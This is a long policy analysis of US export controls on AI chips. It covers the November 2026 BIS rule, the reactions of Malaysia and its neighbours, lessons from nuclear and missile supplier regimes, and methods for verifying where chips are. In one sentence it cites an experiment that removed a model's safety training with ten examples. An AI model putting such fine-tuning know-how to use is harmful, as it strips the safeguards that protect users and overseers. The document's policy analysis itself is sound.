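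The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. Unusually, BIS did not write the rule itself. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule came out just as President Trump left for a trip to Asia that included talks with Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). It targeted China, but much of the immediate burden fell on third countries.

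One part of the rule deals with data centres that rent computing power to companies from China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides such companies with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

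989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips.

The threshold is based on computing power, so it takes fewer chips to reach it if they are faster. Only the computing power that goes to restricted customers counts, regardless of the data centre's size. In a national data centre with 100,000 H100s, Chinese companies could use about 0.75% of the chips before this licence requirement applied.

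The rule counts data centres together if they share resources over a network as a single system, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers across several connected buildings. It also covers later changes of use, for example if a company imports chips for Malaysian banks and then rents them to a Chinese developer. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

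Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Washington is threatening to withhold future chips in order to control those already exported. The case for conditional access depends on suppliers acting this way. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements contestable.

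The other main part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file regular reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. The US government has been less strict with China itself than one might expect. It will consider licensing H200-class chips for Chinese buyers, and these can have a TPP of almost 21,000.

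The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that states that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. A state that breaks the terms could therefore lose more than what the chips are worth to it (V − O). Malaysia and Thailand sell a great deal to American customers, so the threat to their other trade could easily matter more to them than the chips.

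The November rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, its national caps, and the special status that had required assurances on human rights. At the end of 2026, American requirements for these importers were narrower than they would have been under the 2025 plan and consisted almost entirely of keeping Chinese companies away from the chips.

### How the five countries reacted

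None of the four South-East Asian governments openly refused. Singapore, where Megaspeed has its headquarters, said it did "not condone" companies that used their links with the country to evade other countries' laws, and began discussing the details with American officials. Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, told CNBC that her government did not want the country to become a hub for passing goods from the United States to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its likely effects.

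Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials acting on a request from the FBI raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found empty server racks. According to Ang, the empty racks suggest that nobody had ever installed the chips there.

Brazil received little attention in the early coverage. Ang's article, for instance, describes the licence requirement as applying to "four Southeast Asian nations" and leaves Brazil out.

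Malaysia had the most to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Banks had become nervous even before the rule appeared. On 13 November, banking executives said about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

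Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply with the American rules and that his ministry would inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Malaysia also began checking with customs whether companies had re-exported chips brought into the country, and a deputy minister confirmed the review in parliament (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). Johari said the government could not simply make accusations, since he had yet to receive evidence of illegal re-exports.

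The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the evidence is plain. Its paper *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are worth 75 times more than Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. China classifies imports by where they were made, while Taiwan classifies exports by where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. The paper estimates the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

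This is good evidence that many AI servers reached China through South-East Asia, but weaker evidence of how many were shipped illegally, because the trade category also includes ordinary servers and the United States approved large sales of AI chips to Chinese companies during part of the same period. It also does not identify the companies involved, which Johari said he needed to know before he could prosecute anyone.

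On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips American companies produce in Malaysia go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said of the American terms that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wanted to advance its electronics industry. But he would not let Washington stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said he had explained this position to President Trump in Manila, on the sidelines of a regional summit. Anwar seems to have been describing a wider trade negotiation, because his remarks concerned exports from Malaysian factories, while the November rule mainly concerns AI chips entering the country.

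Companies moved faster than any government and went further than the rule required. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already been telling its cloud partners to rent at least 51 percent of their capacity to customers from outside China. A week after the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia chips were refusing to supply cloud firms that planned to rent any capacity to Chinese customers, according to two unnamed sources in a CNBC report described in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

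The legal threshold of about 760 chips had in effect fallen to zero for those buyers. A seller that accepts a doubtful customer gains one sale but risks prosecution, so it has good reason to refuse. Importing states may therefore face stricter terms in practice than those they have read or negotiated. However, owners also put thousands of Nvidia B300 chips up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and the cost of renting a B300 fell by about 7 percent in a month. A government that wanted compute for its own hospitals, for example, could get it a little more cheaply.

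### Terms on safety, and changes in practice

The table sorts the published terms by the four kinds of condition, with a further column for demands that fit none of them.

| Measure | Diversion | Use | Protection | Safe development | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Security conditions for data centres | Assurances on human rights | Physical security and cybersecurity, secure storage of weights | None | National caps, limits on where companies put their chips |
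| UAE agreement, May 2025 | Protections for American technology | None published | Closer alignment with US security regulations | None published | Investment in American data centres |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Reporting | None published | Security requirements | None published | Limits on quantity |
| UAE's new country group, July 2026 | Effective export controls | None | None | None | Approved list of companies |
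| November 2026 rule | Licences, checks on customers and their owners | None | None | None | Exemption for American companies |

The column for safe development is empty because no published term obliged an importer to test models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or give a regulator the power to stop a release. Individual licences can contain unpublished conditions, so a few such promises may exist. But a secret promise would do little to set a standard for other countries, and nobody outside the two governments could tell whether the buyer had kept it.

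Importers changed their practices in the areas where Washington applied pressure. The UAE tightened its export controls, Malaysia introduced permits for American AI chips in 2025 and ordered customs checks in 2026, and Thailand promised closer scrutiny of data centres. This supports part of the case for conditional access, because governments that feared losing chips acted within months and sometimes within days. Other factors also contributed, though. Malaysia announced its customs checks three days before the rule came out, when the Megaspeed affair was already in the news, and the Indonesian raid followed a police request. Customs officers and commercial lawyers also already knew how to carry out the changes.

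The record since 2025 gives less reason to think that cooperating with Washington protects a country's chip supply. Malaysia had enforced its permits against smugglers, and Singapore had joined Washington's own supply-chain alliance, yet both ended up on the list of five. Washington may have had good grounds, since permits and alliances evidently did not stop the diversion. But neighbouring countries can see that cooperation did not guarantee them access, and a government considering a burdensome safety law would take that into account.

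Proponents of safety conditions can fairly reply that the United States has never tried them. It could do so without a new rule, because BIS can attach conditions to any licence it grants, and companies in the five countries must now apply for one. BIS is also accepting public comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

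## What nuclear and missile supplier groups achieved

Nuclear exporters have attached conditions to their sales for about fifty years, and their main condition goes further than anything Washington has asked of chip importers. A country that wants to buy a reactor has to let inspectors into all its nuclear facilities, including those it built itself. Requiring chip importers to have a national AI regulator would be similarly broad, because the regulator would also oversee models unrelated to the imported chips. Missile exporters mostly agreed to refuse sales rather than attach conditions to them.

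### How the two groups work

Seven large nuclear exporters began meeting in London in 1975, a year after India's first nuclear test. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 participating governments, including the United States, Russia and China. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) describes the group's two sets of guidelines.

Part 1 covers nuclear material and equipment designed for nuclear use, such as reactor parts. The list of these items is called the "trigger list" because exporting one triggers a requirement for safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out to show that material is not going into weapons. The buyer's government must also promise not to use the goods for nuclear explosives, to protect them from theft, and to pass them on only under the same conditions.

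Part 2 covers goods with other industrial uses, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers. The group added it in 1992, after learning that Iraq had bought such goods for a secret weapons programme. Governments judge each of these sales by the risk of misuse. They consider, for example, whether the goods suit the stated purpose and whether the buyer's country has effective export controls.

These conditions cover diversion, use and protection. The general ones do not require the buyer to run its reactors safely, so a country with a badly managed power station could still pass every safeguards inspection.

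At first, safeguards applied only to what a supplier had exported, so a country could admit inspectors to an imported reactor and keep them out of one it had built itself. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017), the United States began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities in 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did the same in 1992. For most of the time between, the group did not meet regularly, so a buyer that disliked the American terms could look for a seller with looser ones. China joined the group in 2004 and then wrote this requirement into its own regulations, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

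The NSG has no treaty and no secretariat, and it decides by consensus. Each government issues export licences under its own law, and nobody checks whether it applies the guidelines properly. The group's most useful tool is a system of notices, in which a government that refuses to license the sale of a dual-use item tells the others, and any of them considering the same sale must consult it first. This resembles the "no undercut" policy that Trager and colleagues want for chips, although a government can still approve the sale after consulting.

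Members try to keep their control lists short. Before adding an item, they ask whether weapons programmes have sought it, how many suppliers exist and whether controls would work. They also discuss removing items that have become too common to control. Developing countries have long complained that the rules keep them from nuclear energy. Reitmann replies that export controls of all kinds cover 2 percent of the European Union's exports and block 0.04 percent. Those figures probably understate the effect because they leave out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

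The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) dates from April 1987 and has 35 members, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. It also relies on consensus and national licensing, according to its handbook (MTCR, 2017). Its strictest category covers rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometres, their main subsystems, and the factories that make them. The MTCR guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny such transfers" whatever their purpose, and rule out sales of the factories. The presumption applies even to space agencies, since a satellite launcher uses almost the same technology as a ballistic missile.

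Members rarely sell such an item, and when they do, the buyer's government must give binding assurances about its use. But the regime has no inspectors and no general arrangement for supplying buyers in return for good behaviour. In Winter-Levy's terms, missile exporters rely on control, unlike nuclear exporters, who use leverage.

### Whether civilian trade spreads nuclear weapons

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) gives reasons to doubt that a buyer's promises outweigh the skills and equipment it gains, which is what a supplier expects when it sells on conditions. Fuhrmann statistically analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the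 risk. He also included short case studies of India and Pakistan, and concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

However, in separate work on the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that governments give nuclear aid to strengthen their allies and to build ties with their enemies' enemies. Many recipients have dangerous neighbours and might want the bomb even without it. Researchers can adjust for known threats, but they cannot measure everything that makes a government feel unsafe.

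Other scholars disagree about which kind of help matters to the spread of weapons. Miller cites work by Matthew Kroenig that ties it to sensitive transfers, meaning bomb designs and enrichment or reprocessing technology. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

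Miller's own objection is that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement on nuclear power but never began to build a reactor. Miller therefore compared countries that had a power reactor in operation or under construction with countries that did not.

| Measure | With a nuclear energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
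| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Share of years spent seeking weapons in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The difference in the chance of starting a weapons programme appears to support Fuhrmann, but countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. Miller ran nine statistical models, combining three measures of nuclear energy with three sets of controls. Countries with energy programmes were less likely to seek weapons in seven of the models, but the effect was not distinguishable from zero at the usual 95 percent level in any of the nine.

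That result rests on very few events. The annual rates imply about 4 new weapons programmes in 780 country-years with nuclear energy and about 11 in 5,418 without, so reclassifying one or two countries could change the result. Miller acknowledges the limited statistical power. The odds of seeking weapons were still 40 percent higher with an energy programme in the model that adjusts for wealth and industry and uses his broadest definition of such a programme. His data are good evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against a modest one.

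Fuhrmann and Miller could both be partly right. If the supplier withdraws, trained scientists keep their knowledge, but a reactor that runs on imported fuel stops. In the simple model of compliance, training raises the buyer's outside option (O) and the reactor mostly raises the value of access (V), so only the reactor gives the supplier more leverage.

Miller also thinks that energy programmes attract attention. He used sixty declassified US assessments of fifteen countries' weapons programmes, and found that American analysts were much less likely to underestimate a country with reactors. They were also much more likely to overestimate it. The share of accurate assessments barely differed, at about 37 percent with reactors and 33 percent without, so closer scrutiny mostly made analysts more suspicious. A state that accepts inspection of its data centres in the hope of clearing its name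 might want to bear this in mind. (Governments choose which assessments to declassify, and the sample may be skewed.)

### Sanctions that suppliers never had to impose

Miller (2014, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*) asked whether threats to withhold trade and support work at all. He compiled a data set of US sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes and analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. Since the late 1970s, the sanctions Washington imposed have mostly failed to stop programmes already under way. Miller still considers the policy a success because the threat of sanctions discouraged other states from starting programmes.

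Suppose ten governments are considering building nuclear weapons, and eight of them depend heavily on American trade and protection. Congress passes a law that makes sanctions nearly certain, and those eight drop the idea. The other two have little to lose and continue even after they are sanctioned. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds two cases, both failures, although the threat prevented eight of the ten weapons programmes. This is a selection effect, because the states that respond to the threat never enter the record of sanctions.

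A state deterred by the threat looks the same as one that never wanted the bomb, so Miller relies partly on timing. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) adds that states dependent on the United States became less likely to seek weapons after Congress passed legislation in the late 1970s. The governments that began programmes later were isolated and had little American support to lose.

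In *Roundtable XI-9*, a discussion of Miller's book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) largely accept that sanctions deterred some states but question how much credit the sanctions deserve. Julia Macdonald notes that the NSG began restricting supply at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of sanctions. Andrew Coe argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to stop both countries' allies from getting nuclear weapons.

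Because of the selection effect, a chip scheme with no visible punishments might be working well. But the American threat against nuclear programs was to cut off military and economic support as well as nuclear supplies, and it deterred states only once Congress had made it credible. American terms for chip access, by contrast, have changed several times in two years.

States must also believe they will benefit from complying. CNAS (2019) criticised the US record on this. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under crippling sanctions. The United States later abandoned a 1994 deal that had frozen North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, though North Korea had by then begun a secret enrichment programme. Bell and Tretter (2023) expect that the United States will find such deals harder to make and uphold in future, and will have to "pay more"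 for them.

### When states can make the technology themselves

Supply controls also matter less once a state can do without the supplier. For nuclear weapons, a state would most likely do this with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and declassified British and American government studies. He concluded that nearly every state could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Small centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect, so inspections only partly solve the problem.

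Few of these countries built bombs. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that most, including Italy and Sweden, seemed content with being able to build one. He thinks they valued their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States more than a weapon, and that norms against nuclear weapons also discouraged them from building one. He concludes that governments should try to influence states' motives, because controls on technology cannot work for ever.

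This is consistent with Miller's findings. American influence outlasted the technical barrier because it depended on trade and military protection. A chip supplier could similarly keep some influence over a close partner that had found other chips, but its own chips would contribute little to that influence.

Missile technology followed a similar course. *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003), by the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry, compares national programmes and gives supplier restrictions and American pressure some credit for ending projects in countries such as Argentina and South Africa. Argentina had been developing its Condor II missile with Egyptian and Iraqi backing, and gave it up in the early 1990s. The restrictions did much less to stop North Korea or Iran. Case studies can trace how a government made its decision, but it is hard to say how much the export controls mattered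 in Argentina and South Africa, because both countries were also becoming more democratic and facing fewer threats at the time.

North Korea then became a supplier. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* reports that it is widely seen as the main source of ballistic missile proliferation, and that Iran has supplied Syria. Braun and Chyba warn that developing countries can escape the older suppliers' controls by trading nuclear and missile technology among themselves. Each state that masters the technology despite the restrictions can thus give the next one an alternative supplier. Huawei's exports could eventually give chip buyers an alternative too.

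### South Korea, Taiwan and the Emirates

South Korea and Taiwan began nuclear weapons programmes around 1970, and soon afterwards began building power reactors to reduce their dependence on imported oil. South Korea also arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which would have given it a source of plutonium. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless Seoul gave up the plant. Miller cites the political scientist Etel Solingen's judgement that losing American equipment and fuel so soon after the 1973 oil crisis might have stalled the South Korean economy. South Korea cancelled the French plant in 1976 and ended its weapons programme by the end of the decade.

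Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy. At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials said they had to accept the American demands, because nuclear power would soon provide half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan dropped its weapons programme, but in 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence that the work had resumed. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor involved. The United States still had leverage as a supplier a decade later, but it needed an informant to learn that the work had resumed.

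Both governments also depended on the United States for their defence. Miller says that threats to withdraw military protection and aid played a key role, and he calls these easy cases for his argument. A threat to stop selling fuel might well have failed on its own. Most middle powers that want AI chips depend less on American protection. South Korea and Japan still rely on it, for example, but India and Brazil do not.

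Sweden, which had no alliance with the United States, became dependent more gradually. It designed its early nuclear energy programme partly to produce plutonium for weapons. By 1963, officials had concluded that reactors running on enriched American uranium would be cheaper, and those came with American inspections. Even before any confrontation, Washington was deliberately keeping the price of the fuel low to make this choice attractive. Sweden also had other reasons to decide against the bomb.

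The United Arab Emirates had no weapons programme to give up. In 2008 it announced that it would build nuclear power stations but would not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. American law requires a bilateral agreement before major nuclear exports, and the UAE's 2009 agreement with the United States made this policy binding. American officials later called it the "gold standard". In December 2009, the month the agreement took effect, the UAE ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium for about $20 billion. The design included American technology, so the consortium needed the US government's consent.

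The UAE gave up little by promising not to enrich uranium. Enrichment rarely makes economic sense for a country with a few reactors, and several countries could sell it fuel. The UAE can also ask to renegotiate if the United States offers another Middle Eastern country a better deal. Other governments were less willing to make this promise. Saudi Arabia resisted the same restriction for years, and in its 2014 agreement Vietnam only stated an intention to rely on the fuel market.

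In all these cases, the buyer needed supplies for many years and could keep its promise while still getting what it mainly wanted, which was electricity. The promise also had a fairly clear test, since a country either has a reprocessing plant or does not, though a hidden one may take years to find. The Korean case also depended on Canada, which could have taken the business.

### Where supplier unity failed

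Suppliers often had commercial or strategic reasons to sell technology that other suppliers wanted to restrict. In the 1970s, European companies were ready to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to several countries that the United States distrusted. Miller reports that American pressure stopped the exports or tightened the safeguards in Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, though it only partly succeeded in some of them. The European countries were mostly American allies and had other reasons to cooperate.

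Rivals were harder to persuade. The NSG's rule on full safeguards has exceptions for reactor safety emergencies and for supply agreements made before 1992. Russia used both to justify sales to India between the late 1990s and 2007. Other members objected that Russia's earlier agreement did not commit it to supply anything, but they could not stop the sales. China relied on the exception for older agreements when it sold reactors to Pakistan. In 2008 the United States itself persuaded the group to exempt India from the rule.

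The MTCR has had a similar problem with its leading member. In July 2020, the United States announced that it would no longer apply the strictest controls to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, which made American models such as the Reaper easier to export.

Political tension has also reduced cooperation. Reitmann reports that NSG members now share less information about refused sales because some see one another as competitors. Without those notices, a buyer refused in one country has a better chance in the next. In a book roundtable that includes Amadae, Miller and colleagues, the book's author credits American leadership for much of the nuclear regime's success and warns that the regime could collapse as American power declines.

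### How AI chips compare

AI chips have some of the features that gave nuclear suppliers leverage. Large data centres, like power reactors, are hard to hide. Chipmaking is also concentrated, more so than the market for reactor fuel was. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those belonged to the NSG.

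The most important difference is that a power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, whereas installed chips need no such deliveries. A supplier that stops delivering fuel can eventually shut a reactor down. Taiwanese officials in 1977 worried about losing half their future electricity supply, while a government with 100,000 installed chips would worry mainly about falling behind.

Nuclear inspectors can also track plutonium by weight, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Chips can be counted in much the same way, but nobody has an equivalent measure of safe AI development. A model that passes its tests can also be altered afterwards at almost no cost. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of computing.

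The nuclear condition also required most countries to give up something they did not badly want. Few governments have ever seriously pursued a bomb, and nearly all had already renounced one by treaty. AI safety conditions would not require a government to give up AI, which should make them easier to accept, but no comparable AI treaty supports them.

Finally, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, while the United States and China have no such understanding about AI chips. Washington and its chipmaking partners could still form a supplier group without China, but they would need to move faster than the nuclear exporters, who took fourteen years to make the American safeguards condition of 1978 their common policy. If the compute needed for a given AI ability kept halving every eight months, it would fall about two-million-fold in fourteen years,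 and even at half that pace more than a thousandfold.

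## Whether a supplier can check how exported computers are used

A supplier that ties chips to safety conditions has to find out where the chips are, who is using them, what they are computing, and whether the people who built the resulting model worked safely. Each of these is harder to establish than the one before. In the simple model of compliance, they determine d, the chance of detection. With the model's starting values for the cost of complying (1), the chance of punishment (0.6) and the loss from a cut-off (4), a state keeps its promise only if

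d > 1 ÷ (0.6 × 4) ≈ 0.42.

The supplier would have to detect more than 40% of violations. American officials have been checking on exported computers since the 1990s, and their record is evidence of whether this is feasible, at least for checks on where the computers are.

### Inspections of exported supercomputers

In 1997 Congress required checks on fast computers sold to the riskier countries in tier 3 of the export rules, such as China and Russia. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a machine rated above 2,000 MTOPS. If Commerce or the Departments of Defense, State or Energy objected, the exporter had to apply for a licence. After delivery, the government had to verify the machine on site.

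Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved the export of 4,092 computers to tier 3 countries, or about 190 a month, with nearly half going to China, according to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999). The law required on-site checks on all of them, although only 141 needed a licence, which GAO took as a sign that the user might have links to the military or to a weapons programme. By January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections, McLoughlin and Fergusson report, although some were for computers that had since become too slow to fall under export controls.

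China allowed no checks until 1998. It then agreed to visits, but the Clinton administration said it could not get any country to accept inspections without notice. In 2002 a Commerce official testified that Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses, the ones inspectors most needed to see. The Clinton administration had also argued that visiting every buyer, whatever its business, would be wasteful. Congress kept the requirement to visit every buyer, and in 2003 the House rejected a repeal by ten votes.

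A visit could confirm that the declared owner had a computer at the declared address, but not what the owner had run on it. Diverted computers were also not always returned once they were found. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer, without a licence, to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, and it was returned to the United States that November. But Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to install 16 IBM computers at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The United States wanted them returned, but after two years of negotiation it settled for Russia moving them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

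In 1998, GAO suggested that the government consider requiring physical modifications to computers bound for tier 3 countries, so that buyers could not upgrade them beyond the permitted speed. This was an early proposal to build export conditions into the hardware. According to GAO, the departments looked at a few other ways of measuring computer performance but never examined physical modification.

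### End-use checks today

BIS now checks exports of every kind with a small staff. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence for risky shipments, and BIS notifies the buyer or its government of the visit. An export control officer then goes to the site, looks for the goods and asks how the buyer uses them. The officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of diversion or misuse. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or had no office at its stated address.

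The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of all the checks. Axios (2025) reported that there were 12 such officers in June 2025, so each would have made about 135 checks in a year. By July 2026, BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress, bureau head Kessler (2026) said that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin".

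The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) has the best figures on results, covering 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, so almost 20 percent had a bad or inconclusive result. The bureau cited this share as proof that the checks work, and they did find violations. But specialists had picked shipments that looked suspicious, so the share is a poor guide to exports in general. The State Department runs a separate programme for arms exports, and slightly under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

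Follow-up was often poor. BIS is supposed to open a preliminary investigation after every unfavourable check, but it did not do so for 7 of the 38. It left 15 of the companies it could not verify off its internal watch list and took more than a year to add another 23. One company had ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where its shipment was supposedly going. The officer recommended putting it on the public list of unverified companies, but nobody nominated it.

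Checks in China are rare. BIS selected 642 shipments to China and Hong Kong for checks in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, out of 9.35 million exports, or about one in 14,600, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). BIS reasonably objected to a similar comparison in the Russian audit because most American exports, such as farm goods, need no such check. The 23 checks that BIS approved but never carried out are harder to excuse, and its managers learned of the failure only from the auditors.

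Even a favourable rating reflects only what inspectors found on the day of the visit. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

Nobody knows how many chips have been diverted in the same way. In the largest criminal case, prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of the American company Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China through intermediaries in South-East Asia. At Burga's price of about $25,000 a chip, the servers would contain at most 100,000 chips, and probably fewer, because the price of a server includes other parts. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than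 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips have been smuggled into China from evidence on how chips leave legitimate supply chains and how many are for sale inside China. It then runs many simulations to reflect the uncertainty in both. The method is sensible, but much of the evidence comes from indictments and press reports, which don't cover smuggling that nobody detected.

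American officials hid location devices in some chip shipments that they thought were at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This can expose a particular smuggling route, but it would be impractical for millions of chips.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its signal

A chip can also help to prove its own location. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends it a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. The server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply that takes t milliseconds means the chip is no further away than

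200 × t ÷ 2 = 100 × t kilometres.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chips are supposed to be in Johor, the Malaysian state next door. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply over fibre in less than about 19 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply would rule it out. (Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, but even then the chip would have to be within 1,500 kilometres.)

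The method gives a maximum distance, and the chip is usually much closer because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a chip in China cannot appear to be in Johor. Delaying the reply only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which AI Frontiers notes is itself suspicious. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that satellite positioning is more precise but easier to fake. Precision matters near borders. Northern Thailand is only a few hundred kilometres from China, so a server would have to be close to the data centre to show which country the chip is in.

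A smuggler could still cheat by extracting the secret key from a chip and giving it to another device near the server. CNAS warns that the security features on commercial chips are not generally designed to resist a well-equipped attacker with physical access to the chip. A government has the means to attempt such an attack. Chips in a warehouse, on a ship, or in a data centre that its owner has disconnected from the internet for security cannot respond to the server, so someone has to check them in person.

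*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared several methods and preferred signal delay backed by physical inspections. CSET expects such a system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks the system's "significant shortcomings" have had too little attention. IAPS expects a software version to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, while CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". Physical inspections would add to the cost.

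Location verification has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the requirements, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when a journalist asked it to confirm his account.

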